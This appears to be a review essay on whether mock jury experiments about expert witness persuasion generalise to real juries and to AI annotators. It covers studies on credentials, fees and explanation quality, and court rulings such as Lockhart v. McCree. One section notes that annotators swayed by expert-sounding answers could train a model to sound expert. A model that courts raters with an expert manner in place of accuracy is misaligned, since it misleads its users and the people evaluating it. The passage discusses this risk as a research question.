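# External validity of mock jury experiments on expert persuasion

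## Mock jury experiments and the question of external validity

In a mock jury experiment, or jury simulation, people act as jurors in a simulated case while researchers randomly vary some feature of the case. They read, hear or watch a version of the evidence, give a verdict, and usually rate the witnesses. Much of what psychologists believe about expert persuasion (the change in lay people's judgments caused by an expert's testimony or by some feature of the expert) comes from these studies. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) traces systematic research on jury decisions to the Chicago Jury Project, which published in the late 1950s and 1960s, and to the founding in 1977 of *Law and Human Behavior*, the first journal devoted solely to psychology and law. Researchers have worried from the start whether simulated jurors behave like real ones.

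External validity is the degree to which a causal finding holds for other people, settings, materials and outcomes. Bornstein notes that the United States Supreme Court cited a perceived lack of external validity as a ground for discounting research on death qualification, the practice of keeping firm opponents of the death penalty off juries in capital cases.

### One experiment from start to finish

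In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) asked whether jurors respond more to an expert's credentials or to the quality of the explanation. For the first of three studies, they recruited 464 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to be United States citizens aged 18 or over, a rough stand-in for jury eligibility, and have a good record on the site. The researchers dropped another 38 people who failed questions meant to catch careless reading.

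All participants read the same vignette, a short written case that takes the place of a trial. The researchers adapted it from a real murder in the 1980s. A college student's car was found empty beside a highway and her body below a nearby overpass, and prosecutors eventually charged a highway patrol officer. The vignette summarized testimony from eleven witnesses and included points drawn out by each side, to imitate examination and cross-examination.

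The researchers then assigned each reader at random to one of five versions of another witness, a DNA expert named Jones. In four of them, he had either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree in molecular biology, and he was either the technician who had collected and processed the DNA or the supervisor who had only reviewed the technician's report. In the fifth, he had a doctorate and one of the parties had hired him to review the lab's work. His photograph and evidence were the same in every version, apart from the lines about his background and who had handled the sample. He testified that genetic traces on the handle of the victim's car door belonged to the officer, which gave readers who believed him a reason to convict.

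Each participant chose guilty or not guilty of first-degree murder, under wording based on California law, without discussing the case with anyone. Participants also rated Jones's expertise on a set of seven-point scales, and rated from 1 to 7 how satisfying they found his explanation.

Readers were randomly assigned a version of Jones, so the groups should be much alike in every other respect, and a difference in their answers too large to put down to chance is evidence that the version caused it. Readers rated Jones as slightly more of an expert when he had a doctorate (6.12 against 5.93 out of 7), but his degree made no statistically significant difference to their verdicts. His closeness to the evidence did seem to matter. Each step closer, from hired reviewer to supervisor to technician, multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by about 1.34. When Gittings and colleagues compared the technician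 and supervisor again with 651 new participants and nearly identical materials, the effect on verdicts almost disappeared, which shows that a finding can fail to repeat before anyone has tested it outside the laboratory.

Other experiments vary this design. Cain and Smith (2025), in *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, used only two versions of a psychologist, with identical testimony and either strong or weak credentials. Instead of giving a verdict, their 425 online participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to find the defendant not guilty by reason of insanity. The testimony took about 45 seconds. Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, measured persuasion through ratings of the expert's credibility and of the value and weight of the evidence, and also asked participants to choose a sentence of death or life in prison.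 The choice of measure matters because a feature of the expert can shift ratings without changing verdicts, as Jones's doctorate did. Students and written cases are common in this literature, and most mock jurors decide alone.

### Why researchers simulate

Researchers usually cannot observe real jury deliberations. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 1508 makes it a crime to record a federal jury's deliberations or voting, or for an outsider to listen or watch, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. In England and Wales, section 20D of the Juries Act 1974 makes it an offence, with some exceptions, to disclose, solicit or obtain information about a jury's deliberations, with a penalty of up to two years. Ross (2024), in *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, cites one research programme that gained access to live deliberations, in Arizona and only in civil cases. Researchers can survey jurors after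 a trial, but the results depend on the jurors' memory and candour. They can also study court statistics, but these record juries' decisions without the reasons for them.

Even if researchers could observe jury deliberations, they could not control what jurors see and hear at trial. A trial happens once, usually before one jury, and jurors encounter the expert's degree, fee, manner and facts together. The side with the better evidence may also find it easier to hire a distinguished expert, in which case a researcher could not tell whether the expert or the evidence had won the case. No court will randomly assign doctorates to prosecution witnesses when a defendant's liberty is at stake. In a simulation, researchers can present the same case to hundreds of people and change a single line.

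As a compromise, a second, "shadow" jury can sit in the courtroom through a real trial and then deliberate for the researchers, a method Ross would like to see revived. A team at Oxford used shadow juries in thirty trials and published the results in 1974, and teams in Illinois and Korea later ran their own. Shadow jurors hear real evidence in a real courtroom, but the room holds only one or two panels per trial, so samples stay small, and the jurors hear whichever expert the parties called.

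### Internal, external and ecological validity

A study has internal validity to the extent that it supports the claim that the feature under study caused the difference among its own participants, in its own setting. Random assignment is the main way to secure it. In all three studies by Gittings and colleagues, participants who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to convict. But the researchers did not randomly assign satisfaction, and people already inclined to convict may have liked the testimony better. In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned readers to a clear or a muddled version of the same explanation. The clear version raised ratings of the expert's knowledge but made no significant overall difference to verdicts, possibly because readers found even the muddled version fairly satisfying.

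Random assignment also doesn't reveal which part of a manipulation caused an effect. Cain and Smith's stronger expert had a doctorate, board certification, over 20 years of experience and about 4,000 forensic assessments, while the weaker one had a master's degree, two years of experience and about 100 assessments. If the two groups of readers differ, the combination of these differences caused it, but nobody can tell which of them mattered.

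Ecological validity is how closely a study's setting matches the real setting of interest. People often confuse it with external validity. Bornstein, for example, put "ecological" in his title, though most of the work he reviews tests whether results hold up with different participants or a different medium, which is a question of external validity. A study can have either kind of validity without the other.

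The Scottish Government commissioned a mock jury project in which participants watched an hour-long video re-enacting parts of a trial and then deliberated. Ross thinks well of its quality but points out that, for sexual offences, the participants saw only one scripted scenario. A result from one scenario may not hold in another, however realistic the video. In research reviewed by Bornstein, women often convicted more readily than men in simulated rape cases, but researchers found no difference between the sexes in a murder case. A general claim about women jurors based on the rape cases would therefore have been wrong about the murder case.

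One artificial study generalized better. In a 1978 paper that Bornstein describes, Fontaine and Kiger showed students a videotape of a murder trial and varied the defendant's clothes and whether an armed guard stood over him. The students judged him guiltier of the more serious charge when he wore his own clothes under guard, or institutional clothes without a guard, than in the other two combinations. Few people would have predicted this pattern, but a second experiment, with participants from the voter rolls whose average age was 45, produced it again. The success is limited, because both groups watched a tape and nobody tested the finding on a sworn jury.

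### Main effects and interactions

Fontaine and Kiger found an interaction, in which the effect of one factor, the clothes, depended on another, the guard. A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across the levels of the others.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between a main effect of the sample and an interaction. Suppose that 40% of students convict when the prosecution's expert has a bachelor's degree and 50% when the expert has a doctorate, and that the figures for other adults are 60% and 70%. Students convict 20 percentage points less often with either expert, which is a main effect of the sample. The doctorate adds 10 points in both groups, so a researcher could estimate its effect correctly from students alone, but would greatly underestimate how often other adults convict. If the rate among other adults instead rose from 60% to 80%, the doctorate would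 add 20 points among them and 10 among students. Sample and expert would then interact, and the estimate from students would be half the effect among other adults.

Both patterns appear in the literature that Bornstein reviews. In one murder case, students acquitted more often than adults from the jury pool, which is a main effect of sample. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found an interaction: authoritarian attitudes predicted conviction better among other adults than among students. The second pattern is a bigger problem for external validity. Critics of mock jury research often point out that students are more lenient, or that online volunteers are younger than jurors. These differences may well be real, but they undermine a finding about experts only if leniency or age also changes how strongly people respond to the expert.

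A study also usually needs many more participants to detect an interaction than to detect a main effect of similar size. In their second study, Gittings and colleagues found that readers thought a man's explanation less satisfying when he had only a bachelor's degree, while for a woman the degree made no difference. They could not establish the same interaction in their third study, which had 738 participants. A small study that reports no interaction between sample and expert is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

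### Real jurors and annotators

Annotators are people paid by an AI developer or its contractor to rate or compare a model's outputs. Typically, an annotator reads a question and two answers and marks the better one, or scores a single answer for accuracy or helpfulness against written instructions. The developer uses these judgments to train the model to give the kind of answer annotators prefer, or to measure how well it performs. Like jurors, annotators have to judge claims they may lack the knowledge to check. If they rate an answer highly because it sounds expert, the developer may end up training the model to sound expert.

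Someone might draw two inferences from a mock jury experiment, and they are easy to confuse. The first is from mock jurors to real jurors, who are summoned by a court, hear live witnesses, and deliberate to reach a joint verdict on an actual person. The second is from mock jurors to annotators.

The experiment with the five versions of Jones is fairly weak evidence for the first inference, about real jurors. Gittings and colleagues concede that online materials are shorter, simpler and less vivid than a trial, and their participants neither deliberated nor decided a real defendant's fate. Some of these gaps are smaller for the second inference, about annotators, because a paid online worker who reads text on a screen and judges it alone is fairly close to an annotator at work. But a mock juror gives one verdict on whether a man committed murder, after reading an expert's testimony and the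 defence's cross-examination, whereas an annotator grades the text itself, usually with no opposing side to point out its flaws.

A more realistic study can produce findings that apply less readily outside juries. In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one with sound research and one without, and then deliberated towards a unanimous verdict. The researchers distinguished central information, the substance of an expert's argument, from peripheral information such as credentials. A cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker research helped individual jurors side with the sounder expert. Groups were more likely to reach the verdict that fitted the better science when jurors who already favoured the sounder expert talked more about peripheral matters. The individual finding might have a counterpart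 in the work of someone who rates answers alone. The group finding may be informative about juries, but it has no obvious counterpart in that work because it concerns how jurors persuade each other.

Mock jury findings can be applied to real jurors or to annotators, and neither inference depends on the other. Even if mock and real juries agreed closely, annotators might respond to experts differently. If mock and real juries disagreed because real jurors deliberate, that would be no reason to doubt a finding about people who judge alone. Each inference is a case of transport, which means applying an effect found in one population and setting to another under stated assumptions. Applying the effect unchanged assumes that the differences between the two settings do not, on balance, alter its size. For real jurors, the differences that might alter it include deliberation and the consequences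 of a verdict. For annotators, much of the doubt concerns the task, because nobody in the experiments described here was asked to say which of two answers was better.

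## What the experiments report about persuasion by experts

Most experiments on expert persuasion test a theory that social psychologists developed for persuasive messages in general. In the 1980s Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, and separately Shelly Chaiken, proposed that a message can change someone's mind by two routes. On the central route, people examine the arguments, and good arguments persuade them more than bad ones. On the peripheral route, people avoid that effort and rely on other cues, such as the speaker's title or good looks, or the number of arguments regardless of quality.

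The theory also predicts that people will examine an argument only if they have both the motivation and the ability to do so, and will otherwise rely on peripheral cues. Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague tested motivation in 1981 by having people listen to a proposal for comprehensive exams in the final year of university. Some were told that it came from a national commission on higher education, others that a high-school class had written it. The commission was much more persuasive than the class among listeners whom the exams would not affect. Listeners whom the exams would affect responded to the quality of the arguments, and the source made no difference. Ratneshwar and Chaiken tested ability ten years later, and reported that people relied on a source's apparent expertise when a message was complex but considered the content when it was easy to follow.

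Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, applied the theory to the courtroom. They assumed that jurors are motivated to follow the argument because they want to reach a fair verdict, but may be unable to follow it when the testimony is very technical. If so, an expert's credentials should matter more when the testimony is complex than when it is simple.

Taking the peripheral route is sometimes reasonable. A juror who cannot check the reasoning of two biochemists has some reason to prefer the one with the better record, and Gittings and colleagues point out that considering who hired a witness can be sensible. In the group experiments by Salerno and colleagues, talk about peripheral matters was associated with better verdicts.

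### Credentials and complex testimony

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel recruited 54 adults around Princeton, New Jersey, through newspaper advertisements and flyers in a retirement community. Their median age was 48, and a third had served on a jury. They watched a one-hour video of a civil trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The defence admitted the exposure, so the dispute was over whether PCBs had caused the illness. All the evidence on causation came from two professors, one for each side. The video included opening and closing statements and instructions from the judge, but no cross-examination. Participants watched in small groups without talking and then answered a questionnaire alone.

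Only the plaintiff's expert varied. In the strong-credentials version, he had degrees from prestigious universities, worked at a similar one, had published 45 articles on cancer and edited a biology journal. In the moderate-credentials version, he had degrees from little-known institutions, a post at a large state university and far fewer articles. In the complex version of his testimony, he said PCBs caused "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". In the simple version, he said they caused liver disease and diseases of the immune system. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the two versions equivalent in content. The defence expert always had strong credentials and spoke in jargon.

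For each condition, the table gives the share of participants who found for the plaintiff, followed by participants' average estimate of the probability that PCBs had caused his illness.

| | Strong credentials | Moderate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Complex testimony | 91%; probability 96% | 64%; probability 49% |
| Simple testimony | 64%; probability 53% | 83%; probability 70% |

As Cooper and colleagues had predicted, the effect of credentials depended on how complex the testimony was. When it was complex, strong credentials added 27 percentage points to the plaintiff's share of verdicts and 47 points to the estimated probability. When it was simple, the expert with moderate credentials did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

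The verdicts come from few participants, and one of the published tests looks wrong. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of .001 for the gap between 91% and 64%, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand experiments. But the percentages and group sizes imply about 11 verdicts for the plaintiff out of 12 in one group and 10 out of 16 in the other. For those counts, the test they used, Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about .18. The interaction is still significant on the same counts, with a p-value of about .035, though the published value is below .01. The probability estimates are better evidence, because the difference is very large and each participant could answer anywhere from 0 to 100. However, the researchers assigned 19 small groups to the conditions rather than 54 individuals, and if people who watched together reacted alike, the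 sample size overstates the amount of independent evidence.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors relied mainly on content when the testimony was simple, but the experiment could not measure how strongly anyone responded to the content because it was the same in every condition. A fuller test would also vary the quality of the argument and check whether it mattered more when jurors could follow the testimony. The theory also does not explain why a distinguished expert should be less persuasive when he speaks plainly. The researchers speculate that participants expected difficult language from him and disliked having their expectations upset.

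The three experiments by Gittings and colleagues, with 1,853 participants in all, isolated the effect of one credential, a doctorate rather than a bachelor's degree. The doctorate slightly raised ratings of the expert's general expertise in all three experiments but never had a significant effect on verdicts. The expert's evidence supported a guilty verdict, and the odds of a guilty vote were 1.41 times as high with the doctorate in the first experiment but slightly lower, at 0.87 times, in the second. By comparison, the verdicts in the PCB trial imply an odds ratio of more than six for strong credentials combined with complex testimony.

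Several differences between the studies could account for this. Both versions of the PCB expert had a doctorate, but they differed in prestige, publications and an editorship. Gittings and colleagues think that older studies may have credited education with the effects of qualifications that often accompany it. The PCB participants could also compare the expert with an opposing one, while participants in the DNA experiments read testimony from only one expert. Sample size could also matter, because a small experiment can reach statistical significance only if the observed difference is large, so significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the true effect.

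Gittings and colleagues chose DNA evidence partly because it was unfamiliar and complex, which would give participants a reason to rely on credentials. In their second experiment, participants rated the expert with a doctorate higher on general expertise but not on expertise in the specific case. On case expertise, the technician who had handled the sample scored higher than the supervisor (5.90 against 5.62 out of 7).

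### Experts who display their knowledge

An expert can also show expertise while testifying. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) compared a very knowledgeable expert with a less knowledgeable one, changing the expert's credentials, assertiveness and familiarity with the case together with the clarity and substance of the testimony. The participants were 136 psychology students, averaging 19 years old, who took part for course credit. Each watched a five-minute video from the sentencing phase of a murder trial, in which a forensic psychologist testified that the defendant was likely to offend again. No opposing expert testified. Without deliberating, the students rated the expert, the risk of future violence, and how likely they would be to choose death or life in prison without parole.

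The students noticed the difference in knowledge, rating the more knowledgeable expert at 39.8 on average and the other at 36.0, on a scale from 5 to 50. But this difference did not significantly change how trustworthy or confident they thought the expert was, how far they agreed about the risk, or which sentence they favoured. They liked the more knowledgeable expert less, with an average rating of 35.6 against 39.6.

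Even this one effect is uncertain. Its p-value was .020, above the .01 threshold the researchers had set to allow for the number of comparisons, but they still reported the result as significant. The more knowledgeable expert also told the court "as far as I know I've never been wrong", so students who disliked that witness may have been reacting to the boast rather than the knowledge.

The researchers suggest that jurors set a minimum standard, which anyone the court accepts as an expert will usually meet, and pay little attention to differences above it. This would fit the DNA experiments, where an expert's doctorate did not affect verdicts, but not the PCB trial, where both experts were professors and the more distinguished one still had an advantage. The researchers add that their own two experts might have differed more in influence if the students had seen them side by side.

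### The expert's fee

Unlike credentials, fees can count against an expert. In *Hired Gun Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) ran three experiments on the suspicion that an expert is a "hired gun" who will say whatever the paying side wants. In the first, mock jurors heard complex scientific testimony in a civil case from an expert with a high or low fee and strong or weaker credentials. In the second, all the experts had strong credentials, and the researchers varied the fee and how often the expert had testified before. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who charged a lot and testified often.

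The third experiment again compared simple and complex testimony. The hired-gun effect reappeared and was most likely when the testimony was complex. On the two-route account, jurors who cannot follow the science look for another reason to accept or reject the testimony, and a large fee gives them a reason to reject it.

A later experiment tested the effect of removing the reason for suspicion. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, 275 mock jurors from across the United States watched an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts. In some versions, one expert was "blinded", meaning that an intermediary had chosen and paid the expert, who reviewed the case without knowing which side had requested the review. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the plaintiff when testifying for the plaintiff, and roughly halved those odds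 when testifying for the defence. This is an effect on verdicts, unlike most of the results on credentials.

Gittings and colleagues found no differences when they compared the hired reviewer with the other DNA experts who held doctorates. But they did not tell participants his fee, how often he testified, or which side had hired him. Cooper and Neuhaus found their effect in experts who were both highly paid and frequent witnesses, so the DNA result is at most weak evidence against it.

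### The quality of the explanation

In all three experiments by Gittings and colleagues, participants who were more satisfied with the expert's explanation were more likely to vote guilty, and satisfaction was the only consistent predictor of verdicts. Each extra point of satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.88 in the first experiment, 1.53 in the second and 1.44 in the third. If half of the participants at one level of satisfaction voted guilty, about 65%, 60% and 59% would do so at one point higher. Satisfaction alone also accounted for about half of the variation in ratings of general expertise. Gittings and colleagues call it the only consistent predictor of perceived expertise as well, but that is too strong, because the doctorate also raised those ratings in all three experiments.

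These figures are correlations, and their causes are even less certain because participants gave their verdict before rating the explanation. The ratings of expertise and satisfaction also came close together and may partly reflect one general impression of the witness.

In the third experiment, Gittings and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the clear or the muddled explanation, but the contrast was weak. The muddled expert spoke less fluently and less confidently and often said "like", yet average satisfaction was only slightly lower, at 5.67 compared with 6.06 for the clear expert. That may be why verdicts did not differ significantly.

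The researchers also report an indirect effect, in which the clear explanation raised perceived expertise and higher perceived expertise went with more guilty votes. Random assignment supports only the first step. The second is another correlation, because the researchers did not manipulate perceived expertise separately, and something else, such as a general leaning towards the prosecution, could explain it. So far the experiments have shown that a satisfying explanation improves jurors' opinion of the expert, but not that it persuades them, though it may well do so.

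The third experiment also tests the two-route account. Under that account, participants turn to credentials when an explanation is hard to use, so the doctorate should have helped the muddled expert more than the clear one. Gittings and colleagues found no such interaction in ratings of expertise or in verdicts. The test was fairly weak, however, because satisfaction fell so little, and rambling speech is a different obstacle from technical vocabulary.

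### Informing jurors or persuading them

All of these experiments test what makes one expert more persuasive than another. Courts, however, admit experts to help jurors understand the evidence, and a witness could be very persuasive without doing that. In *Does expert psychological testimony inform or influence juror decision making?*, Kovera, Gresham and colleagues (1997) tried to separate informing jurors from persuading them.

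Participants watched a simulated trial for child sexual abuse. In some versions, the child had prepared for her testimony and was calm and confident. In others, she was emotional, confused and uncertain. The trial contained either no expert testimony or one of three forms of it. In the standard form, an expert summarized research on abused children. The repetitive form added a second summary, and the concrete form added a hypothetical scenario that connected the research to the facts of the case.

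The researchers varied the child's behaviour so they could see whether an expert changed how jurors used it. If testimony informs jurors, they should pay more attention to behaviour that research associates with abuse, whereas if it merely persuades them, they should move towards the side that called the expert, whatever the child's behaviour. Repetitive testimony made the child's account more convincing, but standard and concrete testimony did not. Concrete testimony made jurors more sensitive to the relevant behaviour, while standard and repetitive testimony made them less sensitive to it. The standard testimony was a plain summary of the research, which is a natural way for a scientist to testify.

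These results do not fit the two routes neatly. Hearing the research twice gave jurors no new argument but still helped the side that had called the expert, as one would expect if jurors took the amount of testimony as a cue. The concrete version, however, worked through its content. Jurors apparently needed someone to connect the general findings to the child in the case before they could apply them.

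A 2024 meta-analysis of research on jurors and confessions uses almost the same distinction on a much larger scale, with 83 independent samples and 24,860 participants. It measures effects with Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different studies can be compared. Compared with no confession, a confession that police had not coerced raised convictions by 0.70, and a coerced one by 0.34. Roughly, if half of mock jurors convicted without a confession, about 65% would convict with a coerced confession and 78% with an uncoerced one.

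A coerced confession is poor evidence, so a good safeguard should reduce convictions in coerced cases without affecting the others. The judge's instructions had this effect, which the researchers call sensitivity. Expert testimony reduced convictions whether or not police had coerced the confession, which they call scepticism. On average, the experts made participants doubt confessions in general without helping them tell good confessions from bad ones.

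This average may hide differences between kinds of testimony, as the abuse trial suggests. An expert who explains why people confess falsely and connects the research to the interrogation in the case might do better than one who only summarizes the research. The meta-analysis does not settle this, and its researchers call for more work on which forms of expert testimony help.

### Which results recur

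In more than one experiment, the effect of cues depended on complexity. The PCB and hired-gun experiments are not independent, since Joel Cooper was an author of both, but Gittings and colleagues cite 2016 work by Koehler and others in which participants relied more on an expert's credentials as the scientific technique became more complex. The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants, describes a 2005 experiment by Schuller and others on testimony about damages in a price-fixing case. When the testimony was complex, a male expert won the plaintiff more money than a female expert did.

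The last of these results does not hold as a general rule. Gittings and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found the reverse, with women having more influence when the evidence was complex. In their own experiments, the expert's gender had no effect on verdicts, and the one difference they found in ratings of expertise favoured women. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* also reports no significant effect of gender, although the students found the female expert in its videos more attractive than the male one, which complicates the comparison. Jurors may judge men and women differently in different fields, but anyone who claims this has to explain results in both directions.

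The findings on hands-on contact with the evidence are weaker, because its effect on verdicts did not replicate. Displaying knowledge may make an expert less likeable, but the only support so far is one comparison that did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance.

In these studies, a doctorate, a clear explanation and a display of knowledge all changed how participants rated the expert, but none reliably changed a verdict or sentence. Most of the effects on ratings were small. In the DNA experiments, the doctorate explained only 1 or 2% of the variation in ratings of general expertise. A verdict depends on everything else in the case as well, so a slightly better opinion of one witness may not be enough to change it.

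The exceptions are the PCB trial and the experiment with blinded experts. In both, two opposing experts testified on the main question in a civil case, and jurors had to decide which to believe. The DNA expert, by contrast, was one witness among twelve. A cue may matter most when the dispute between the experts decides the case, but none of these studies varied the expert's importance while holding the rest of the trial constant.

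Whether an expert testifies at all may matter more than who the expert is. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* (Denne, Stolzenberg and Neal, 2021) summarizes a 1994 abuse experiment by Kovera and others, in which mock jurors convicted more often if they had heard an expert. Whether the expert described a syndrome or relied on data from case histories made no difference to their verdicts. The confession experts also changed verdicts, but towards acquittal.

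| Source | Design | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 54 local adults; one-hour video of a civil trial with opposing experts; no deliberation | Strong credentials helped when testimony was complex, clearly in probability estimates and less securely in verdicts |
| Cooper and Neuhaus | Three experiments with testimony in a civil case; fee varied with credentials, frequency of testifying and complexity | Mock jurors disliked and disbelieved highly paid, frequent witnesses, mainly when testimony was complex |
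| Kovera and colleagues | Simulated abuse trial; three forms of expert testimony or none; child calm or confused | Concrete testimony made jurors more sensitive to relevant behaviour; repetition made the child more convincing |
| *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* | 136 students; five-minute video of a capital sentencing hearing; one expert; no deliberation | Displayed knowledge did not change sentences or agreement; weak evidence that it made the expert less likeable |
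| Gittings and colleagues | Three online experiments, 1,853 adults; written murder case; one DNA expert; no deliberation | Satisfaction predicted verdicts; a doctorate and a clearer explanation raised ratings without significantly changing verdicts |
| Meta-analysis of confession research (2024) | 83 samples, 24,860 participants | Expert testimony reduced convictions for coerced and uncoerced confessions alike |

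## Three views of what mock jury results are worth

In the experiments on credentials, fees and explanations, no real verdict depended on the participants' answers. Psychologists and judges have disagreed for decades about how much such answers reveal about real juries. Sceptics think nobody should apply a simulation's results to real juries before checking them against real decisions. Defenders reply that researchers have looked for the distortions sceptics fear and mostly not found them. Other researchers think the answer depends on how a result is used, because it may be good enough for testing a theory but not for changing the law.

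### The sceptics

The psychologists Vladimir Konecni and Ebbe Ebbesen raised the problem in a 1979 article on external validity in legal psychology. Konecni and Ebbesen (1992), in *Methodological Issues in Research on Legal Decision-Making*, warn that researchers can do serious harm by claiming external validity for simulations that nobody has validated. A researcher may find an effect in a simulation and then tell a legislature that juries behave the same way. The simulation alone doesn't support that claim. Someone would also have to compare its results with the decisions of real juries.

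Konecni and Ebbesen's main example is death qualification, the removal of firm opponents of the death penalty from a jury. Several studies seemed to show that this makes a jury more likely to convict. Konecni and Ebbesen thought the evidence was not yet sufficient, and warned that people may accept weak or inconsistent results that support a particular position on capital punishment. They preferred to study how the legal system actually reaches its decisions and to build causal models that predict them.

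Some sceptics object to simulation itself, however well it is done. *Jurors of the Absurd?* (Bornstein and McCabe, 2005) quotes the decision researchers Anton Kühberger and colleagues, who argue that nobody would take seriously a researcher who studied how heavy objects feel by asking people to imagine lifting a two-pound weight. A mock juror likewise only imagines deciding someone's fate.

Kühberger and colleagues point out that real decisions also depend on imagination. A real juror might ask how it would feel to have convicted an innocent man, and a mock juror can ask the same thing. The comparison with weight is therefore not quite fair, since nobody has to imagine the weight of an object they are holding. But only the real juror may later have to live with a wrongful conviction, and researchers can't simulate that without deceiving the participants.

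### Diamond's six threats

Shari Seidman Diamond, who studies juries, published a critical review of simulations with Wayne Weiten in 1979, taking research on the characteristics of defendants as its test case. Her later position is milder than that of Konecni and Ebbesen. Diamond (1997), in *Illuminations and Shadows from Jury Simulations*, regards simulations as a significant improvement on informal speculation about juries, and thinks the more realistic ones produce better and more persuasive results. But she also identifies six common features of simulations that could make their conclusions wrong:

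1. Inadequate sampling. Students or online volunteers may respond to an expert differently from the people a court would summon.
2. Inadequate simulation of the trial. A short summary leaves out most of what jurors see and hear. Cain and Smith's psychologist testified for about 45 seconds, which is too short for listeners to lose the thread or grow tired of the witness.
3. No deliberation. Other jurors may correct a mistake that someone deciding alone would keep, or they may adopt it.
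4. Inappropriate dependent variables, meaning that the study measures the wrong outcome. Juries return verdicts, but researchers often ask mock jurors to rate a witness or estimate a probability.
5. No corroborating field data. If nobody has compared the result with what happens in real trials, its agreement with them is a guess.
6. Role-playing. Mock jurors know that they are acting a part, and may give the answer they think a juror ought to give.

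A recent review shows why the choice of outcome matters. *Mock Jurors' Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims* (Millar, Weare and Willmott, 2025) examined 21 sources, many of which compared cases with male and female victims. Half of the sources found that the victim's gender had no effect on verdicts, although the research also indicated that mock jurors held harsher attitudes towards male victims. A researcher who measured only attitudes might have predicted a difference in verdicts that half of the sources did not find. In the DNA experiments, the doctorate similarly affected ratings and verdicts differently.

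The other threats are differences between a simulation and a trial, and the lack of field data keeps researchers from knowing whether those differences matter. Diamond makes the related point that the field lacks both a theory and a body of data that would show when the more expensive, realistic features are crucial. Without them, a critic can raise all six threats against almost any study, its researchers can dismiss all six, and neither side has to say how large an error to expect.

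### What three courts objected to

According to Bornstein and McCabe, American appellate courts have generally been reluctant to base decisions on jury simulations, although some courts have been receptive. The three rulings Bornstein and McCabe discuss most fully all concern the death penalty.

The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). Arkansas tried Ardia McCree for murdering a shop owner during a robbery. The judge removed eight prospective jurors who said they could never vote for a death sentence, a practice called death qualification. The jury convicted McCree but chose life imprisonment over death. McCree argued that death qualification had biased the jury towards conviction, and he offered 15 social science studies in support. A federal district court concluded from this evidence that death-qualified juries were more prone to convict, and an appeals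 court found substantial support for that conclusion.

The Supreme Court thought the evidence had serious flaws. Only six of the 15 studies claimed to measure an effect on decisions about guilt. Three of those had already come before the Court in 1968, when it called the data "too tentative and fragmentary", and it thought nothing about them had changed since except their age. The participants in the other three had not sworn an oath to apply the law, and their decisions did not affect a real defendant. Two of these three studies also left out deliberation. The Court had "serious doubts" about the value of these three studies for predicting the behaviour of actual jurors.

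The Court assumed for the sake of argument that death qualification made juries somewhat more prone to convict, and still held that the Constitution allowed it. A footnote confirms that the ruling does not ultimately rest on this criticism of the studies. A lawyer who cites *Lockhart* as a decision that mock jury evidence is worthless therefore overstates the ruling. Konecni and Ebbesen nevertheless approved of the Court's conclusion about the research, and criticized the California Supreme Court for being more open to the same kind of evidence.

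Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Lockhart v. McCree*, conceded that data from actual trials would have strengthened McCree's case. But such data are very hard to obtain, because nobody can see what a differently selected jury would have done with the same evidence. If courts accepted only evidence from real verdicts, defendants would have almost no way to prove this kind of bias even if it existed.

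In *Free v. Peters* (1994), the Seventh Circuit considered how well jurors understood the instructions they receive before deciding on a death sentence. According to the opinion, a federal district judge had relied on a study by Hans Zeisel, who had worked on the Chicago Jury Project. The judge found the instructions unconstitutionally confusing and ordered the state to resentence James Free. The appeals court found several faults in Zeisel's study. Bornstein and McCabe report that the first "fatal flaw" was that the test setting was not comparable to a sentencing hearing, which they take to mean that Zeisel's participants did not set real sentences.

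The Missouri Supreme Court made more specific objections in *State v. Deck* (1999), which also concerned sentencing instructions. It discounted a study of how well people understood such instructions because the participants "did not act as jurors". They had considered hypothetical facts that differed from those of the case, without hearing witnesses, looking at physical evidence or deliberating with eleven other jurors.

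The lack of deliberation is a good reason to be cautious about a study of comprehension, because a juror who understands an instruction can explain it to one who does not. The objection about different facts is much weaker, because researchers rarely use the facts of the case in which a lawyer will later cite their work, and the objection would therefore rule out nearly all general research. Bornstein and McCabe think judges more broadly prefer information about the case before them to aggregate data.

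These objections identify differences between a study and a trial, but they do not show that the effect would differ at trial. McCree's studies compared people who could never impose a death sentence with everyone else. The missing oath would undermine that comparison only if swearing one affected the two groups differently. Jurors who promise to follow the law might set their attitudes aside, which would bring the groups closer together, but that claim needs its own evidence.

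Bornstein cites a 1992 study by Reifman and others, which found that people who had served on real juries did not understand their instructions very well either. This suggests that poor comprehension does not arise only because mock jurors are playing a role, though it does not show that the jurors in Free's or Deck's case were confused.

### The defenders

Robert Bray and Norbert Kerr answered the early critics in 1979. They found that most simulations used students and written summaries, and called for careful studies of the people, behaviours and settings the results would apply to. But they concluded, in a passage that Bornstein quotes, that "the pattern of results does not warrant the negative reactions of some evaluators". Kerr and Geoffrey Kramer later argued that questions of ecological validity are ultimately empirical. Kerr and Bray returned to the subject in *Simulation, realism,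 and the study of the jury* (2005).

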